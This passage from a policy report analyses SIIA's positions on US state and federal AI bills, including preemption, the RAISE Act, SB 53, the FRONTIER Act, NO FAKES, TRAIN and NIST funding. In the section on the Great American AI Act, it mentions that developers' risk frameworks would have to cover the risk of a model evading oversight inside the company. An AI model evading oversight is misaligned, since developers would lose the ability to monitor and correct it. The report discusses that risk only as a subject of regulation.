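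SIIA's opposition to New York's RAISE Act is harder to explain as a preference for federal law. In May 2025, SIIA signed a letter to New York legislators with several other groups, including Chamber of Progress (2025), a technology industry association. The groups argued for rules on "specific misuse of AI, rather than broad, pre-emptive regulation of foundational models". ("Pre-emptive" here means acting before harm occurs, not overriding state law.) That argument would apply equally to a bill in Congress. SIIA later asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, but she signed it in December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

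Whether SIIA objects to a duty itself or only to a state imposing it therefore depends on the duty. SIIA had endorsed risk assessment, documentation and transparency in its own blueprint, so its resistance to those parts of SB 53 looks like an objection to California imposing them. Penalties are different, because in 2023 SIIA did not want new federal enforcement powers either. The blueprint does not mention incident reports or whistleblower protection. In its New York letter, SIIA objected to regulating the model at any level of government, a position it seems to have softened by the time of the Roadmap seven months later.

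### The SANDBOX Act and the White House framework

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the first of the federal bills, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply for waivers, for two years at a time, from federal regulations that get in the way of a product. SIIA endorsed the bill in a statement, and the Senate Commerce Committee included the endorsement in a press release. A company with a waiver would still have to comply with state AI laws, so SIIA's support is better evidence that it wants lighter federal regulation than that it wants a single national rulebook that preempts state laws. The bill went to Cruz's committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

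The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026, which Trump had directed officials to draft in his executive order, was much closer to what SIIA had been asking for. According to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, it makes recommendations in seven areas, from child protection to the preemption of certain state AI laws. Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy* says the framework calls for regulatory sandboxes, reliance on existing sector regulators and industry-led standards, and no new federal body to write AI rules. In 2023, SIIA had also recommended relying on existing agencies and not creating a new regulator. But the framework was only a set of recommendations, and Congress still had to decide what obligations to the public developers would take on in return for preemption.

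### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish risk frameworks and reports. Each would also have to hire an independent auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing center at NIST. The auditor would check compliance twice a year, according to Roll Call, and the framework would have to cover the cybersecurity of nonpublic model weights and the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company.

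Much of this resembles SB 53, including the revenue threshold. The audits go further than California's law.

| Duty | SIIA's 2023 blueprint | California's SB 53 | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and documentation | Yes, where appropriate | Published framework | Published framework and reports |
| Incident reports | Not mentioned | To the state | Required |
| Independent audits | Not mentioned | Not required | Twice a year |
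| Whistleblower protection | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties | No new enforcement powers | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, per day or per violation |

Roll Call described the draft's penalty as up to $1 million a day, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gave it as $1 million per violation. For a company that takes 30 days to fix a single violation, the difference could be $29 million.

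Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers would get three years of preemption in return. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes a clause that would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate what happens once a model is deployed. On that reading, a state could not tell a developer how to test a model during training but could regulate a chatbot built on it. SB 53 would be at serious risk, but parts of it might survive, since a duty to report an accident involving a released model might count as a rule about deployment.

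The draft's preemption clause could reach more developers than its main federal duties, which would fall only on large frontier developers. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the preemption as covering state laws on frontier models, but the quoted clause applies to "any" model. It could suspend a state law on how smaller companies train medical models, for instance, even though those companies would owe none of the new federal duties. Critics of the 2025 moratorium had made a broader version of this objection.

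Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so sweeping. Other critics of the draft's approach saw the states as the first line of defence for children who use chatbots. The exception for deployment partly answers that concern, because most rules about chatbots and children apply to the product. The state lawmakers who had opposed preemption in the defence bill had a broader complaint, and a three-year limit would not satisfy a legislator who objects to losing the power to regulate AI even temporarily.

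The draft includes two things SIIA's own documents ask for: national rules for foundation models and reliance on NIST. But its preemption would expire, and it would leave in place the state laws on deployment that the blueprint would have preempted. It also includes audits and fines that SIIA would probably have resisted in 2023. If SIIA accepted those from Congress after fighting a milder law in California, that would be strong evidence that it cares more about which level of government regulates AI than about what the rules require.

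### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that depend on the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting.

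Its preemption clause was narrower than the draft's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects: risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Congress would set its own rules on those subjects, so this version comes closer to replacing state law than to simply removing it. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, and their protections for minors, according to a summary by PRIA, a website that tracks legislation. The word "new" could cause trouble, because the clause plainly covers a law that a state passes next year, but California could argue that it does not affect SB 53.

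On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that switched to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. SIIA has asked for preemption in order to override such laws. A floor might still help its members a little if most states accepted the federal minimum and stopped writing their own laws, but no company could count on that.

As of late November, Trahan had not released the full revised text. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It too will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

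### Other trade groups

Technology associations want a national standard but disagree on what to give up for it. After the FRONTIER Act was introduced, TechNet, which represents technology executives, called the June draft "a constructive starting point" and said the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. NetChoice, another industry group, criticized the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" as a threat to trade secrets. In its blueprint, SIIA calls for federal oversight and insists on protecting trade secrets, which gives both groups something they want.

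SIIA's 2025 newsletters did not quantify the benefit of preemption, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has tried to. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reported. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate therefore depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it is of little use for estimating what a company now spends to comply with differing state laws.

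The closest comparison to SIIA is the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents makers of software for businesses and has often sided with SIIA in the states. BSA (2025) opposed SB 53, and it signed the same letter as SIIA against the RAISE Act. But BSA (2026) proposed narrower preemption than SIIA, under the slogan "Preempt With Precision". If Congress regulated only frontier safety and preempted only state laws on that subject, SB 53 could be overridden while Colorado's AI Act stayed in force. SIIA's 2023 formula covers "AI oversight" in general, so it would put both laws at risk.

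Narrow preemption is easier to defend, because people lose a state protection only where Congress has decided what should replace it. But it would leave many of SIIA's members with the differing state rules they complain about, since most of them use AI or build products with it and do not train frontier models. BSA's members have the same problem, and its proposals go beyond frontier safety. In a July 2026 letter, BSA also asked Congress for rules on transparency and on labelling AI-generated content, and for a national AI standard. Even a precise preemption clause would displace more state law if Congress regulated more subjects.

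## Positions on education, copyright and research bills

SIIA asks for preemption in broad terms, but on individual bills it often names the clauses it wants changed. Its positions on bills are easiest to find in *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), an October letter to House and Senate leaders of both parties. SIIA asked them to pass about 20 bills before the end of the year and not to pass one on export controls. Most of the 20 dealt with research, technical standards or AI literacy, and a few with deepfakes. As SIIA described them, none would have put a new duty on AI model developers.

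### AI in schools

One of the 20 was the LIFT AI Act, which would support K-12 AI literacy by helping to pay for curriculum development, teacher training and hands-on AI tools. SIIA said students needed these skills for a changing workforce. It endorsed the bill again when Representatives Tom Kean Jr. and Gabe Amo reintroduced it in 2025. SIIA also has a commercial reason to like the bill, since schools that teach more about AI will probably buy more from its education members.

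SIIA objected to the LIFE with AI Act, which Senator Bill Cassidy introduced in October 2025. According to SIIA, the bill would update FERPA, the 1974 law on the privacy of student records, and put several new requirements on education technology companies. SIIA said the bill departed from local control of education. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

It is odd for SIIA to appeal to local control of schools, because it tells Congress that fifty sets of state AI rules are too many. Local control could produce many more, since the United States has about 13,000 school districts.

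The strongest argument for SIIA's position is that a school district choosing an AI tutor acts as a customer rather than a regulator. If a district in Ohio bans the tutor from its classrooms, the company can still sell the same product in Oregon, but a state law on how developers train models could change the product for everyone. Mohr (2026) made a similar distinction in *Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr*, telling a House subcommittee that the Roadmap would override state rules for foundation models and any state law that treats a product differently because it uses AI, but would preserve "sectoral uses within state or local control". Schools fit that exception well. Support for the LIFT AI Act is also consistent with it, because the bill offers schools help and lets them decide what to teach.

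This defence works for rules about what schools do, but not for the LIFE with AI Act's requirements on companies. The Act would set one federal list of duties for everyone who sells software to schools, which is close to what SIIA wants in other markets. SIIA also knows that local variation raises costs for its education members. In 2025 it hosted a webinar on the National Data Privacy Agreement, a standard contract that saves districts and companies from negotiating privacy terms one by one. Local control may explain why SIIA opposes federal rules for schools, but it probably objects to new duties for companies more because of what they would cost its members.

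SIIA is more comfortable with federal action that brings money or encouragement. In its 2025 agenda, it asked for federal funds to help states and districts adopt education technology. When the Education Department proposed priorities for AI in education that year, SIIA stressed AI literacy for teachers as well as students, research and development, and the protection of student data in its comments.

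SIIA and its members also took part in the White House's "Pledge to America's Youth", a set of voluntary commitments on AI education. A White House article on major commitments featured SIIA and eight of its members: four technology companies (Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta) and four education publishers (Pearson, Cengage, McGraw Hill and Houghton Mifflin Harcourt). These companies may disagree about copyright, but they all want schools to use AI products. Mohr attended an event of the White House's AI education task force, and federal officials spoke at a reception SIIA held afterwards.

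### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control realistic AI replicas of their voice and appearance. The right could last up to 70 years after death, and heirs could license it. Damages would start at $5,000 per work and could reach $750,000 per work for an online service that made no good-faith effort to comply.

In 2024, SIIA opposed the bill as "too broad". Paul Lekas accepted that current law had a gap but preferred the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or distribute them. SIIA's October letter praised that act for taking account of free speech and the liability of intermediaries such as online platforms. The Senate passed the current version of the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). SIIA also championed the TAKE IT DOWN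 Act, which became law in May 2025. It makes publishing such deepfakes a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

By September 2025, SIIA was trying to amend the NO FAKES Act rather than stop it. It told members that the sponsors appeared to be considering changes aimed at its "top priorities". Senators Marsha Blackburn and Chris Coons introduced a revised version with several colleagues on May 20, 2026, according to Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) notes a new exclusion for nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions.

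SIIA still had concerns about the bill, and on June 16 it sent them to congressional leaders in a joint letter with three other trade associations, CCIA, NetChoice and TechNet. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously two days later. S&P Global (2026) reported that major technology firms also supported the bill by then, so SIIA was more cautious than part of its own industry.

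Mohr testified on June 30 that SIIA supported a federal right over digital replicas but wanted four corrections to the bill. The bill targets tools designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas, and Mohr feared that lawyers could stretch the definition to cover general-purpose AI. He asked for a clear exemption and a general requirement of intent. The committee had already addressed purely coincidental resemblance, but Mohr wanted more protection. He also asked Congress to specify which duties would apply to app stores, private cloud storage and other services outside the bill's definition of an "online service".

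His complaint about removals is harder to dismiss as self-interest. A person could request a video's removal by sending a notice with an electronic signature, but the person who posted it could contest the removal only by signing a document in front of a notary, and on many services could not contest it at all. A comedian whose legal parody was removed would face more paperwork than the politician who complained about it. Because damages could reach $750,000, most services would probably remove videos before checking whether the complaints were valid.

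The remaining correction concerns preemption. Mohr said the clause would displace state claims only over replicas "in an expressive work" and would keep every state law on digital replicas that existed on January 2, 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which covers imitations of a person's voice and makes distributors of some software liable, would stay in force. In *Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors* (2026), RIAA, the record labels' trade association, claims that the bill would create "one national rule". Mohr's argument is more convincing, because companies would still have to follow the older state laws. The exception for those laws may be difficult to remove because Blackburn represents Tennessee.

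Mohr's solution would preempt more state law than the Roadmap's general formula. He wants Congress to preempt state rights of publicity, which let people control the commercial use of their identity, as they apply to digital replicas. Yet he also told the subcommittee that these laws are technology-neutral, and the Roadmap would leave technology-neutral laws to the states. The conflict is limited because state law would still cover other uses, such as a company printing a singer's photograph on a mug. SIIA's request is also easier to defend than the 2025 moratorium was, because Congress would create a federal right to replace the state one.

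The bill has since stalled in the Senate. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz single-handedly blocked it on September 30 and describes the move as part of a long dispute with Blackburn over AI regulation. This bill, too, will lapse in early January.

### AI training and the TRAIN Act

SIIA has not taken a side on whether AI developers need permission to train on copyrighted works. Developers usually rely on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without a licence. *Comments of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023), sent to the US Copyright Office, left the question of permission to the courts. SIIA acknowledged that its members might disagree about particular cases but said they all thought legislation was premature.

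SIIA supported its publishers on some points. It said that works keep their copyright when they appear on the internet, that developers should respect an owner's decision to restrict access, and that policymakers should encourage licensing. Many members were already selling licences for AI training. SIIA warned against copying Singapore's broad exemption for text and data mining, and it took a hard line on companies that copy works to sell them as training data. It compared them to a copy shop, which can't sell copies of an article just because a student may be allowed to photocopy it for her own study.

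The Copyright Office asked whether AI developers should have to keep and disclose records of the material used to train their models. SIIA supported some transparency about AI in general, as long as this did not expose trade secrets, but opposed "special disclosure requirements for AI systems as a matter of copyright policy". It saw no evidence that discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other, had failed copyright owners.

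The TRAIN Act would create such a disclosure process by letting a copyright owner ask a federal court to subpoena a developer's training records, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025). The owner would have to swear to a good-faith belief that the developer had used the work. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless the developer could prove otherwise, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators*. In June 2026, Steptoe still listed the bill as only introduced.

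SIIA does not appear to have taken a public position on the TRAIN Act. Its 2023 comments suggest that it would oppose the bill, though it left open the possibility of reconsidering once the courts had decided the first cases. The comments also don't address the problem the bill is meant to solve. Discovery helps a copyright owner who has already sued, but a small publisher may not want to pay for a lawsuit just to learn whether a developer used its books.

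Other publishing groups have been less cautious. The Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild back the bill, according to Publishers Weekly's *Senate Bill Tries Again to Make AI Training Transparent* (2025). STM, an association of scholarly publishers, supports the goals of both the bill and the CLEAR Act, which would require developers to report the copyrighted works they train on. Publishers who want disclosure rules can therefore work through these groups and rely on SIIA for other issues.

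SIIA sometimes takes no position on a bill when its members disagree. In his June 2026 testimony, Mohr discussed proposals to let courts block foreign piracy websites. Some of SIIA's publishers want courts to have this power, but its members also include infrastructure companies that would have to carry out the orders. Mohr said SIIA had "no position" on the legislation because its members disagreed, though he listed safeguards that any such law should include. A similar disagreement could explain SIIA's silence on the TRAIN Act, but SIIA has not said so.

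In *Artificial Intelligence and Registration of Computer Software* (2024), another letter to the Copyright Office, SIIA said that some members had asked it to refine its position on whether works made with AI, especially computer code, are original enough for copyright. In its 2023 comments, SIIA had said that a series of human-written prompts could be enough in some cases.

### Research, standards and money for NIST

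SIIA has fewer internal conflicts to manage on research. In 2024 SIIA endorsed seven AI bills on the day the Senate Commerce Committee approved them, including these three:

- The CREATE AI Act would authorise the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which provides researchers with data and computing power. SIIA said it would open AI research to more people and strengthen US competitiveness.
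- The Future of AI Innovation Act would formally establish the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that works with developers on testing and security risks. SIIA wanted one body to coordinate the government's work on frontier models.
- The VET AI Act would have NIST create places to test AI systems and support standards for evaluating them. SIIA expected this to increase trust in AI.

None of the three bills became law before that Congress ended. SIIA's 2025 agenda still asked Congress to establish the research resource and strengthen voluntary safety oversight. Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito reintroduced the VET AI Act in 2025 and quoted SIIA in their press release. The Trump administration has renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Obernolte's Great American AI Act would give the center the statutory basis SIIA wanted.

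In its October 2024 letter, SIIA also said Congress needed to authorise the safety institute in order to "preempt state legislation" that might bring onerous rules and liability. The institute could not have overridden a state law, so SIIA presumably meant that state legislators would see less need to act if the federal government was already testing models. SIIA warned that California would probably legislate if Congress did nothing, and California enacted SB 53 less than a year later. A voluntary testing program might not have prevented the law, since SB 53's duties are mandatory.

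SIIA also cited the institute in arguing against the ENFORCE Act, which would have made it possible to require export licences for AI models. SIIA said this could slow American companies and help foreign competitors, and it asked Congress to give the institute time to develop a more nuanced approach.

All this depends on funding, which authorising a program does not provide. SIIA told Congress that NIST was paying for the institute out of other resources and that the institute had far less funding than its British counterpart. This left it short of computing power for tests and limited its work on evaluation methods. SIIA warned that the United States would come to rely on Britain to test models built mostly by American companies. Its letter did not propose a dollar amount.

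The funding request matters more if SIIA gets the preemption it wants. If Congress overrode SB 53 and relied on an underfunded NIST instead, the public would have less protection than it has today.
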